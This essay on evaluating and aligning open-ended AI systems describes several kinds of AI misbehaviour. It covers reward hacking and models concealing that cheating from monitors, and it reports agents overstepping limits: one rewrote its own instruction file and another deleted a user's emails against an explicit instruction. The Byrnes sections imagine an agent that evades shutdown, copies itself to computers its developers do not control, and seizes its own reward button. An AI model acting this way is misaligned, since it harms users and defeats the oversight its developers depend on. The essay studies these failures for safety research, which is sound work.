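| Course 1 (gaps) | Walker A | Walker B | Walker C |
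| Course 2 (stumps) | Walker A | Walker B | Walker C |
| Course 3 (gaps) | Walker C | Walker A | Walker B |

Courses 1 and 2 look different but count as the same because the same walkers do well on both. Course 3 counts as new, even though it looks like course 1, because it tests something that walker C does better, and nobody has to know what that is.

But ANNECS counts solved problems, and that number can be a poor guide to the number of abilities. Five hundred courses might all require the same jump. The count also can't measure anything a walker could do outside an obstacle course.

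### Ratings without people

When systems play against each other, their results can provide a measure of strength with no human player involved. The usual method is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. If A and B have ratings R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

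Suppose a new system rated 1,500 plays an older one rated 1,700. The exponent is 200/400, or 0.5, and 10<sup>0.5</sup> is about 3.16, so the new system's expected score is 1/4.16, or 0.24. If it wins, its rating rises in proportion to how surprising the win was. With a common multiplier of 32, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points. The new ratings are 1,524 and 1,676.

Any ability that helps a system win will raise its rating, even if nobody has noticed the ability. But ratings are relative, so they stay the same if every player improves equally. Researchers can detect such progress by keeping old versions as opponents.

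A single rating also can't represent strengths that depend on the opponent. Suppose A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. Each wins half its games, so all three have equal ratings, and the formula predicts an even match for every pair. Similarly, KataGo's results against other strong programs gave little indication that it would lose to attackers that amateurs could beat.

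### Looking for the parts

Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, would look inside the system instead. They object that systems like POET reuse whole skills without breaking them into parts that could work elsewhere. They call the parts "primitives", meaning small operations such as comparing two things or checking an answer, and they suggest measuring how a system combines them:

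| Proposed measure | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Primitive Reuse Index | How often the same operation appears in different families of tasks |
| Compositional Depth Generalization | Whether the system can solve problems that need longer chains of operations than those in training |
| Primitive Discovery Yield | How much newly learned operations improve results and speed up learning |
| Open-ended Curriculum Robustness | Whether the system can still combine operations into solutions when the mix of tasks shifts |
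| Transfer-as-Recomposition | Whether the same operations can cope with a changed world, as when an agent that walks to a target has to swim there |

An operation for checking answers would probably be general if it appeared in nine out of ten families of tasks, but if it appeared in only one, it would more likely be a trick specific to that family.

These measures were proposals when the paper came out in June 2026, with no results from any system. Momennejad and Raileanu do cite evidence that researchers can find such operations. In earlier work, a team identified a language model's pattern of activity for one operation as it planned a route between cities. When the team added that pattern while the model worked on a mathematics contest problem, the operation appeared in its response.

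Researchers are most likely to find operations they already know how to describe, as with the human chess concepts found in AlphaZero. Even a complete list of operations wouldn't give a complete list of abilities. The paper shows mathematically that a finite set of operations can produce unlimited combinations if the system can keep using its results as inputs. Twenty operations can form about 10 trillion different chains of ten. Testers could recognize every operation and still not know which chain finds flaws in an operating system.

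### Why familiar tests mislead

Ordinary benchmarks name an ability, but they may not measure it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, gives several reasons in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, based on her keynote at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference. A model may have seen the questions during training, which is called contamination. It may have seen similar questions and filled in the answer from those. It may also use a shortcut, an accidental pattern in the questions that gives away the answer.

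Mitchell's group found signs of shortcuts when it tested three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, on puzzles called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows how some colored grids change, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The researchers also asked for the rule in words. When people produced the right grid, they gave the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. The models received each grid as text, with an arbitrary number for each color, and in one puzzle a model based its rule on the numerical values.

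The same puzzles could also make a model look less capable than it was. When the models received them as images, they sometimes stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid because they had misjudged its size.

Even when a system uses no shortcuts, its success on a narrow test may be weak evidence of the broad ability the test is supposed to measure. Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures that ability. Mitchell warns that a test can be valid for people but not for machines, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point about IQ tests.

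A system trained without human data would largely avoid contamination, because it would never have read the test questions. But it could still find shortcuts. Construct validity would probably become a bigger problem, because nobody knows which of the system's skills would occur together.

Careful experiments can uncover an ability that nobody was testing for. Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany, answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. He had been watching for slight changes in the questioner's expression and using them to decide when to stop tapping. Pfungst couldn't hide these changes in his own face even when he tried.

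Pfungst discovered what Hans could really do by finding out when he failed. Researchers can study an AI system in the same way, but only after they notice it doing something that needs explaining.

### Research skills are outgrowing the tests

An ability to do AI research would matter especially, because a system that had it could help build its successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks related skills using a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The report also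 found that these abilities were becoming harder to measure.

A test can't show the limits of a model's abilities if it has too few tasks the model fails. METR's Ajeya Cotra described this problem in March 2026 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks would help, but the LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

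The same proportional increase in task length can also mean different increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For the AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

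The trend seems more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the typical difference between people, would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. No person had completed some of the tasks, so METR estimated how long a person would take. Such estimates get harder to defend as systems move beyond what people can do, and they make no sense for tasks that no person could ever finish.

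Construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, is a problem here too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons, the length of tasks a model can complete, estimated from benchmarks with those that companies reported for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

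METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment, including one in which models had to design new tests for AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Still, the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. If they keep improving, machines might devise tests for abilities that people wouldn't think of, but in November 2026 they couldn't do so reliably.

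### What would the rules catch?

Company policies and laws use abilities, test results or computing power to decide when a system needs extra precautions. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before OpenAI adds an area, it must be able to identify a plausible route to severe harm and measure the relevant abilities, and nobody can do either for an ability that has no name. OpenAI could still catch such an ability indirectly, for example if a new way of reasoning about proteins raised a model's scores on biology tests.

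One of the framework's thresholds is defined by an effect rather than a skill. It is met if AI produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. This would catch any ability that caused the acceleration, whether or not anyone had identified it. But the framework calls this a lagging indicator, because the ability would have been speeding up development for months before the threshold was met.

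Anthropic's policy deals with the delay by applying its threshold for AI-accelerated progress if the company observes or expects the speed-up. In an amended November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Outsiders can't easily check such a judgment. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data that autumn, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers.

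The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". An entirely new ability can't match anything on record. But the Act, as adopted in 2024, also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, so it would cover such a model even if nobody knew what the model could do.

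But computing power is only a rough guide to ability. By outside estimates, AlphaGo Zero used a few percent of that amount, and it wouldn't count as a general-purpose model under the Act because it can only play Go. A system can also improve without further training of its model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it rewrote the code around a fixed language model.

Under the Act, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can consider the model's "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". Adaptability is closer than the threshold to what makes an open-ended system hard to test in advance. The Commission's 2025 code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behavior. Both provisions can apply without anyone naming an ability first, but they depend on testers coming across it.

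In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill that would go much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Someone would have to choose the tasks, and that choice would affect which systems are banned. An ability with no human counterpart might not count under this definition. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity" by any means, so it would include dangerous abilities that nobody has named. But regulators could hardly test a system against it directly without risking the outcome they want to prevent.

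The bill also lists "precursor" traits, which would allow regulators to act before a system reached superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. Broad traits are more likely to cover a system whose dangerous ability nobody has recognized, but they also cover many systems that have no such ability.

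Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives the bill little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. Besides banning superintelligence, the bill would pause development of the most advanced AI systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Those systems would then need federal approval before deployment, so examiners would review every one regardless of its known abilities. They would still have to decide what to test for, and a system that kept learning could acquire new abilities after approval.

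## Can anyone set the aims of an open-ended system?

An ability that nobody has tested for would be less worrying if people could be sure what the system would use it for. Developers usually try to control this through the reward, but in open-ended learning the reward may look nothing like what they hope to get. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three levels:

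1. The ideal objective is what the designer hopes for. It includes things that usually go without saying, such as not hurting anyone.
2. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm actually rewards.
3. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents come to want, if they can learn for themselves.

When someone trains a program to recognize cats, the ideal objective and the explicit incentive nearly match, because the designer wants accuracy and the algorithm rewards it. In open-ended learning, the explicit incentive is often only a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. Novelty search, for example, rewards robots for finishing somewhere new, in the hope that one will reach the goal. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't decide what companies make.

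### If evolution had been a project

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate how much the three levels can differ by treating biological evolution as if someone had started it to create intelligence that does good. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection to that aim, yet evolution produced human intelligence. People came to want things that had helped their ancestors reproduce, such as food and sex, but those desires no longer match reproduction very well. People use birth control, and in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does.

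Safety researchers often cite this history as a warning, since the process selected for one thing and the agents ended up wanting another. Ecoffet and colleagues draw a more unusual conclusion, that "nearly everything of moral worth" came from people going beyond evolution's incentive. Reason evolved because it helped people survive, but people then used it to question their desires and build institutions that serve other ends. They argue that a society that did everything it could to maximize reproduction would have eliminated love, justice and creativity as inefficient.

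This is hard to reconcile with safety work that tries to bind a system to a stated objective. Such work often starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of ability can be combined with almost any goal. A superintelligence built to make paperclips might understand that paperclips are trivial and still turn the planet into them. Researchers who accept this thesis try to write an objective that captures everything people care about, and they count any departure from it as a failure. In open-ended learning, the designer may want the agents to depart from the explicit incentive, because that incentive was only meant to get them started.

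However, evolution also produced the people judging this case. We think the departure went well because we have the values that came out of it. A designer who had wanted as many descendants as possible would see birth control as a malfunction. An AI that outgrew its training might be just as satisfied with the result, while people, like that designer, might see a malfunction. Ecoffet and colleagues mention the hope that intelligent agents might converge on the same moral judgments if there are objective moral truths to find, which philosophers still dispute.

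People have had mixed results when trying to steer evolution. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals in about 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest caused ecological havoc and didn't solve the problem. Breeders chose which animals reproduced in every generation, but nobody could control the toads after their release.

Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations, but they suggest experiments to measure how much control is possible. Researchers could stop an open-ended search partway, make several copies, and run each with different random events to see how far the results diverge. They could also use novelty search to find as many new behaviors as possible without ever crashing a robot into a wall. This is difficult because the program usually learns whether a new behavior causes a crash by trying it.

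### A reward that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton, who want rewards to come from measured results, accept that no single measurement could serve every user. They propose a neural network that assembles the reward from many signals, depending on what the user asks for. If someone asks an assistant to improve their fitness, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback then adjusts the combination. We can write the two levels like this:

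Lower level: choose the behavior π that maximizes the reward r<sub>φ</sub>

Upper level: choose the settings φ that maximize the user's feedback on π

The settings φ determine which signals count and by how much. If the user complains of exhaustion, the upper level might give sleep more weight and steps less. The lower level does most of the learning and needs no human ratings, so a little feedback could guide learning from a lot of experience.

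Silver and Sutton hope this will let people correct mistakes as they appear. An agent could notice that it was causing concern or distress and change its behavior. If its job were to make paperclips, the reward would change in response to people's alarm long before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits a loophole. They add that, as with human goals, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

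They also think that the slow pace of real-world experiments, such as drug trials, could naturally limit how fast AI improves itself. This limit would be weakest in computing, where an agent can test an idea in seconds. Silver's own company plans to train agents in simulations, which would avoid the delays of real-world experiments. Kahn takes its hiring of Junhyuk Oh, who worked on DiscoRL, as a sign that it will also use AI to automate some of its reinforcement learning research, which would avoid them too.

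### How a fitness assistant could cheat

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will probably be reinforcement-learning agents. He works full time on how to give such agents good aims, and he thinks Silver and Sutton's plan would produce agents that don't care whether people live or die.

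Byrnes begins with specification gaming, another name for the reward hacking that DeepSeek's team tried to avoid. In a boat-racing game called Coast Runners, an agent scored more points by circling in one spot while on fire than it would have by finishing the race. He expects the fitness assistant to find similar tricks. It could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, drug the user to lengthen their sleep, or force them to exercise on pain of death.

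Some invented numbers make it easier to see what user feedback can and can't fix. Suppose the reward is the number of steps in thousands, plus hours of sleep, minus a tenth of the resting heart rate. The user then complains about the absurd step counts, so the system stops counting steps beyond 12,000. Finally, it adds two points for each point of the user's satisfaction rating, which runs from 0 to 10:

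| What the assistant does | Readings | Original reward | With steps capped | With rating added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests walks and an earlier bedtime | 9,000 steps, 7.5 hours, 70 beats | 9.5 | 9.5 | 25.5 (rating 8) |
| Puts the tracker on a paint shaker | 60,000 steps, 6 hours, 75 beats | 58.5 | 10.5 | 14.5 (rating 2) |
| Forces the user to exercise | 40,000 steps, 6 hours, 55 beats | 40.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 (rating 0) |
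| Forces the user to exercise and to give a rating of 10 | 40,000 steps, 6 hours, 55 beats | 40.5 | 12.5 | 32.5 (rating 10) |

The cap shrinks the rewards for cheating, but honest advice still scores lowest. The rating works much better, because honest advice then scores higher than both the paint shaker and the forced exercise. It fails only when the assistant can control the rating, so the method works best while the agent is weak. An app that can only send messages can't force anyone to exercise, though it might learn to flatter or nag its user into a better rating.

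Byrnes makes the same objection to signals of distress and happiness, because an agent could force people to smile or stop them from complaining. He doesn't think the upper level solves this. If it can adjust the weights on 100 signals but every combination rewards some dangerous behavior, which he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit", adjusting them only moves the agent from one danger to another.

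Recognizing distress also doesn't make an agent care about it. In an example from Byrnes, an observer watches a man stand in a queue and come away with ice cream. The observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but will join the queue only if they already want some. Most people also have social instincts that make them want to fit in and care how others feel. An agent without such instincts could learn to predict distress very accurately, as a hunter predicts an animal's movements, and use that knowledge to avoid complaints.

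### Aims that fit only the training

Even a perfect reward might not produce the right aims. In goal misgeneralization, an agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but differs from it in new conditions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with a video game in which the agent had to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

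Byrnes explains why this could matter more for agents that plan ahead. A plan earns no reward until it is carried out, so such an agent chooses plans using a learned forecast of how good each would be, called a value function. Training repeatedly adjusts the forecast to match the rewards the agent receives. The fitness assistant's forecast might come to give high ratings to plans that raise the step count, because in training the count rose only when the user walked. The forecast would then be wrong about the first plan that raised the count some other way.

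In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that this worry applies to fewer cases than people might expect. If an agent keeps learning while it works, the reward will soon correct most bad forecasts. The exceptions are actions nobody can undo, such as editing the reward itself, and actions the agent deliberately never tries. His example of the latter is a person whose learned values keep them from ever taking an addictive drug, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some alcoholics go further and take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, so that their rewards will match their values.

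We admire people who do this, as Ecoffet and colleagues admire people for going beyond evolution's incentive. But a developer would have good reason to worry about an AI that altered its own reward to protect its existing values.

### When the agent can foresee the fix

Developers already handle both problems through trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, change the reward or the environment if they don't like the result, and train it again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, and to make a lot of money. He thinks it will fail once an agent can anticipate the developers' response and plan around it. An agent that expects its developers to switch it off for faking step counts could fake them only when nobody is checking, or behave well until it has copied itself to a computer they don't control.

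Silver and Sutton count an agent's ability to work around broken hardware as a safety benefit. But an agent with the wrong aim could use the same ability to avoid being switched off.

Trial and error therefore has to produce good aims before the agent becomes this capable. Developers may not be able to tell whether it has, because an agent with good aims would behave the same way as one waiting for a chance to act on bad ones. Early warnings such as clumsy lies might appear, but Byrnes fears that developers would train those away and believe they had solved the problem.

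Silver told WIRED (*The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*) that simulations will help because researchers can see how an agent treats others, including less intelligent agents. Simulations are a sensible way to catch open cruelty or cheating before an agent can do harm, but they are less useful against an agent that can recognize a simulation and has a reason to behave well in it.

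Byrnes considers two other options. Developers could reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, which would give the agent less reason to seize power. But it would then lose the ability to make long-term plans, which Silver and Sutton consider one of the main attractions of their approach. Developers could instead accept that the agent has bad aims and try to stop it from acting on them, but they would then have to try to outwit an agent that keeps getting more capable.

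He concludes that if one of these agents seems kind, people can be almost certain it is pretending. This claim is stronger than his argument supports. Nobody has built an agent of this type that can make such plans, and his drug example suggests that an agent might refuse to tamper with its reward even when it could. It is much harder to dispute the weaker conclusion that Silver and Sutton haven't explained how to prevent any of this.

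### Would cheating hold these systems back?

One reader replied to Byrnes that developers may have to solve most of specification gaming before these systems can become very capable. AlphaZero couldn't cheat its reward, because the rules of chess determine who wins. A system rewarded for research might learn to write papers that look good but present ideas that don't work. Its real abilities would stop improving until developers found a better reward, and the methods they used to find it might also help them give the system better aims.

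Byrnes thinks developers could avoid the problem with a reward button. Someone could ask an AI to earn a billion dollars, then press the button only after carefully checking the bank account and making sure they wouldn't regret it. They wouldn't need to know how to earn the money, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The AI would have to learn from rare, delayed rewards, but Byrnes expects researchers to make that possible anyway on the way to general intelligence. The system would be profitable, but it would want the button pressed and would cooperate only until it could take control of the button itself.

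They disagree largely about how well people can check an AI's work. The reader thinks checking a solution is usually far easier than finding one. Byrnes agrees that this is true of many products, but not of research on AI alignment, where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound. With a reward button, an AI would be rewarded for convincing those experts, whether or not it was right.

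Another reader expected developers' fixes to work in ordinary cases and fail in extreme ones, so the outcome depends on how capable the AI is when they fail. If they fail early, before AI can automate AI research, companies will have to invest in a real solution. If they last long enough, AI could help find one. The dangerous case is in between, when AI can speed up the development of its successors but nobody can trust its work on alignment. Someone replying doubted that companies would learn from early failures at all.

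### What recent models do

Evidence about specification gaming now comes from language models trained further with reinforcement learning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, cites a 2025 experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks. The model learned tricks such as making a program quit before all the tests had run, and it often stated in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. When the researchers penalized such reasoning heavily, the model learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. Byrnes expects correction to fail when an agent can foresee it, but this model learned concealment simply because training rewarded it.

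A model that learns to cheat can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests and then trained it on tasks where they worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious requests, which nobody had trained it to do. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly found that common fixes can hide such broad misbehavior until something in the context triggers it.

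More capable models still cheat. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR found that this model cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested. The model exploited bugs, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide what it had done. METR's estimate of its time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was counted, and METR considered none of the figures reliable.

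Such behavior also occurs outside tests. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* summarizes another METR report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR documented 44 incidents inside these companies, including some in which agents cheated or overreached. It is impossible to say how common this was without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out.

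These findings count against the view that models must stop cheating before they can become capable. They do fit a weaker view, that specification gaming may be slowing progress in work that is hard to check, but not much elsewhere. AI has made its most impressive advances in mathematics, where a proof checker is very hard to fool. GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on Epoch AI's research task and overstated its results, much as Byrnes's first critic predicted. If the weaker view is right, programming, including finding security flaws, would keep advancing.

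*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that the problem is built into training, which has to compress complicated human values into a single score or a pass-or-fail check and so inevitably leaves something out. Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward can change what is left out, but it still has to reduce those values to a single number.

### What human text contributes

All these models began by learning to predict human text, so starting that way clearly doesn't prevent cheating, though it may make worse aims less likely. Byrnes thinks today's language models usually behave decently because prediction turns what they observe directly into what they do. A model that learns how a helpful person would answer a question can produce that answer without needing a reason to be helpful. By contrast, watching Ahmed queue for ice cream doesn't directly lead the agent to copy him.

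He guesses at the odds of a model producing a difficult proof to illustrate how much of its ability comes from text. A network with random parameters might produce the proof with a probability of 10<sup>−50</sup>. Learning from text might raise this to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks to 30%. On these numbers, text multiplies the probability by 10<sup>47</sup> and all later training by 300. Much of the model's behavior, including habits unrelated to proofs, would still come from people.

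Later training can erode the influence of human text. Human raters who reward kind answers can't distinguish a model that will stay kind from one that will act against them when it gets the chance. Automatic checks reward success however the model achieves it. Byrnes therefore expects the benefit of human text to shrink as reinforcement learning accounts for more of what a model does, and cheating by recent models lends some support to his view.

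Human text is also a flawed source of good aims, since it is full of lies, threats and revenge. Ravi Mhatre, whose firm has invested in Ineffable, told WIRED that Silver's approach may be a better way to build AI with good aims because it depends less on learning from human behavior. But a system can learn to deceive without reading about deception. Poker programs trained through self-play, for example, learned to bluff because bluffing wins money.

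Starting from human text probably makes human-compatible aims more likely, at least while later training remains a fairly small influence. The main reason is that human text teaches a model what people leave unsaid. Someone who asks for help getting fit doesn't add that the assistant mustn't drug them, but a language model has learned from human writing that they wouldn't want this, and will usually act accordingly. An agent that learned only from its own experience would have to find out what people object to by doing it, ideally in simulation, and would still need a motive to avoid it.

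Huang and Lin say Silver's superlearner uses neither pretraining nor imitation, so its developers would have to supply that reason through the reward. Byrnes thinks a suitable reward probably exists, because some very capable people are also kind, and something in the human brain must make kindness rewarding. He is trying to work out what it is, but says no one can yet write it as code.

He also thinks AI developers have one advantage over evolution. Evolution could shape people's aims only indirectly, by selecting the drives that shaped what people wanted, while developers can write an agent's drives directly. They could lose that advantage if a fully open-ended system invented new agents and chose their rewards. Developers would then be in the position Ecoffet and colleagues describe, setting the conditions and waiting to see what the agents came to want.

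## Could people still understand and correct such a system?

Developers who set the conditions and wait would need to notice and correct anything that went wrong. Hughes and colleagues argue that people can do this only as long as they can learn from what the system produces. They conclude that a system must keep itself understandable to its human observers to be both useful and safe.

### Is a system useful only if people understand it?

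If that were true, developers would have a commercial reason to keep their systems understandable. But people often use things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane discovered how it relieves pain. A trading firm could make money from a machine's strategy that none of the firm's staff understood.

Customers need some way to check that a product works. A clinical trial can show that a drug cures a disease, but a two-year trial can't reveal harm that takes 20 years to appear. Someone who understood how the drug works might predict that harm. Understanding is most useful when checks are slow or incomplete, but a seller may have little reason to pay for it if other people would suffer the harm.

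Hughes and colleagues have a better case about directing the search. They warn that a system exploring all of mathematics, or all possible proteins, could get lost among obscure theorems and useless proteins. People couldn't steer it back without some idea of which results matter. But they would need to know only what a protein does, not how the system came up with it.

Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggest that the more useful version of a system can be the one whose reasoning is harder for people to read. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how the model performed on unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% at best when it could carry forward only its own visible notes. When OpenAI's software also preserved internal reasoning that ARC Prize couldn't see, it scored as much as 99.9%, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. The gap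 may come mostly from better memory, so it doesn't show that hidden reasoning is better in itself. But a customer comparing scores and prices would still choose the version with the hidden reasoning.

### Safety checks that go out of date

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should address the risks of open-ended systems before deploying them. They point out that a fixed reward gives people a clue to what a system will do, since training favors behavior that earns more of it. A system that seeks novelty offers no such clue. Its developers give up some control in return for creativity, and guidance that once suited the system may not suit it after it changes.

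A safety check can therefore go out of date. Sheth and colleagues define the risk of an artifact A, as estimated at time t, as

R<sub>t</sub>(A) = E[h(A) | M<sub>t</sub>]

Here h(A) is the harm the artifact would do, and M<sub>t</sub> is what the observer has learned by time t. An artifact is acceptably safe if its risk is no more than a limit, ε. Certification fails if there are later times t′ and t″, with t < t′ < t″, for which

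R<sub>t</sub>(A<sub>t′</sub>) ≤ ε and R<sub>t</sub>(A<sub>t″</sub>) > ε

Suppose a system designs a new chemical every month, and an inspector sets a limit of 0.01 expected injuries per chemical. In January, the inspector estimates that February's chemical has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring five people. That is 0.005 expected injuries, so the chemical passes. The inspector also estimates that December's chemical will have a 1 in 100 chance of injuring 20 people. That is 0.2 expected injuries, 20 times the limit. Approving February's chemical therefore doesn't mean that December's will pass.

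Both estimates use what the inspector knows in January, so the formula counts only dangers they can already foresee. If the January estimate for December's chemical had also been 0.005, and the chemical had then injured 20 people, the formula would record no failure, even though this case is more worrying. Comparing January's estimate with a new one made in December would reveal the failure, provided the inspector had learned enough by then.

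Novelty alone also doesn't make later artifacts more dangerous, since a chemical can be surprising and harmless. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in a matching formula for alignment, because the formula needs a separate measure of how well an artifact fits human values.

A system's aims can also shift after people have approved them. Sheth and colleagues cite a report about OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a user's computer. One OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behavior, and nobody noticed the resulting change for two weeks.

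Even after people notice a problem, they may struggle to trace its cause. Engineers often investigate a fault by changing one thing and running the system again. In an open-ended system, a small early change can alter everything that follows, so the fault may never appear in the second run.

### The deleted emails

Sheth and colleagues also discuss an OpenClaw agent belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue then connected the agent to her larger, real inbox. The record of its work outgrew the model's working memory, so the software condensed the record and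 lost her instruction.

The agent started deleting emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it tried to delete them.

This was a long way from open-ended learning. The agent had one routine task, and deleting email isn't a new kind of behavior. Sheth and colleagues accept that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed and present the case as an early sign of what could go wrong. The case does show that a check can become outdated, because the agent behaved well for weeks in a small inbox but not in a large one.

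Yue also knew exactly which action she wanted to prevent. Denying the agent permission to delete anything would have prevented it, regardless of what the agent remembered. Developers can't list every harmful action an open-ended system might invent. They could allow only a short list of safe actions, but that would rule out much of what they hoped the system would discover.

### Why reasoning can become hard to read

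People have a better chance of stopping a bad action if they can read the reasoning that leads to it. But training may gradually make a reasoning model's written working harder to follow. If x is a question, z the working and y the correct answer, training that checks only answers rewards the model for increasing

π(y | x) = Σ<sub>z</sub> π(z | x) π(y | x, z)

The sum covers every possible way of reaching the answer, so clear English and private shorthand count equally if they are equally likely to lead to it.

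DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English with Chinese in its reasoning, was an early example. *DeepSeek-R1* left the model's reasoning unconstrained on the suspicion that human patterns of reasoning might limit it. But bilingual people also switch between languages, so mixing them doesn't show that a model has stopped using human language.

Later models have produced stranger reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) quotes some of GPT-5's reasoning that METR found during an evaluation, including the line "Ear illusions." The paper also describes a 2025 study by Jose, who removed unreadable passages from models' reasoning and found that the models did considerably worse, so the passages apparently helped them.

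People can still read some unfamiliar notation, however. While playing its games, Astra wrote notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Someone who knew the game could work out that this note lists changes to two colored mechanisms, in order.

Sullivan and Koller tested when reasoning drifts away from human language. They trained two versions of three small models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on school mathematics problems, one by imitating worked solutions and the other by rewarding correct answers. They then cut the models' solutions off partway and had other models guess the answer from the working so far. The reward-trained versions of Llama and Gemma were harder to follow than the versions trained by imitation, but for Qwen there was almost no difference.

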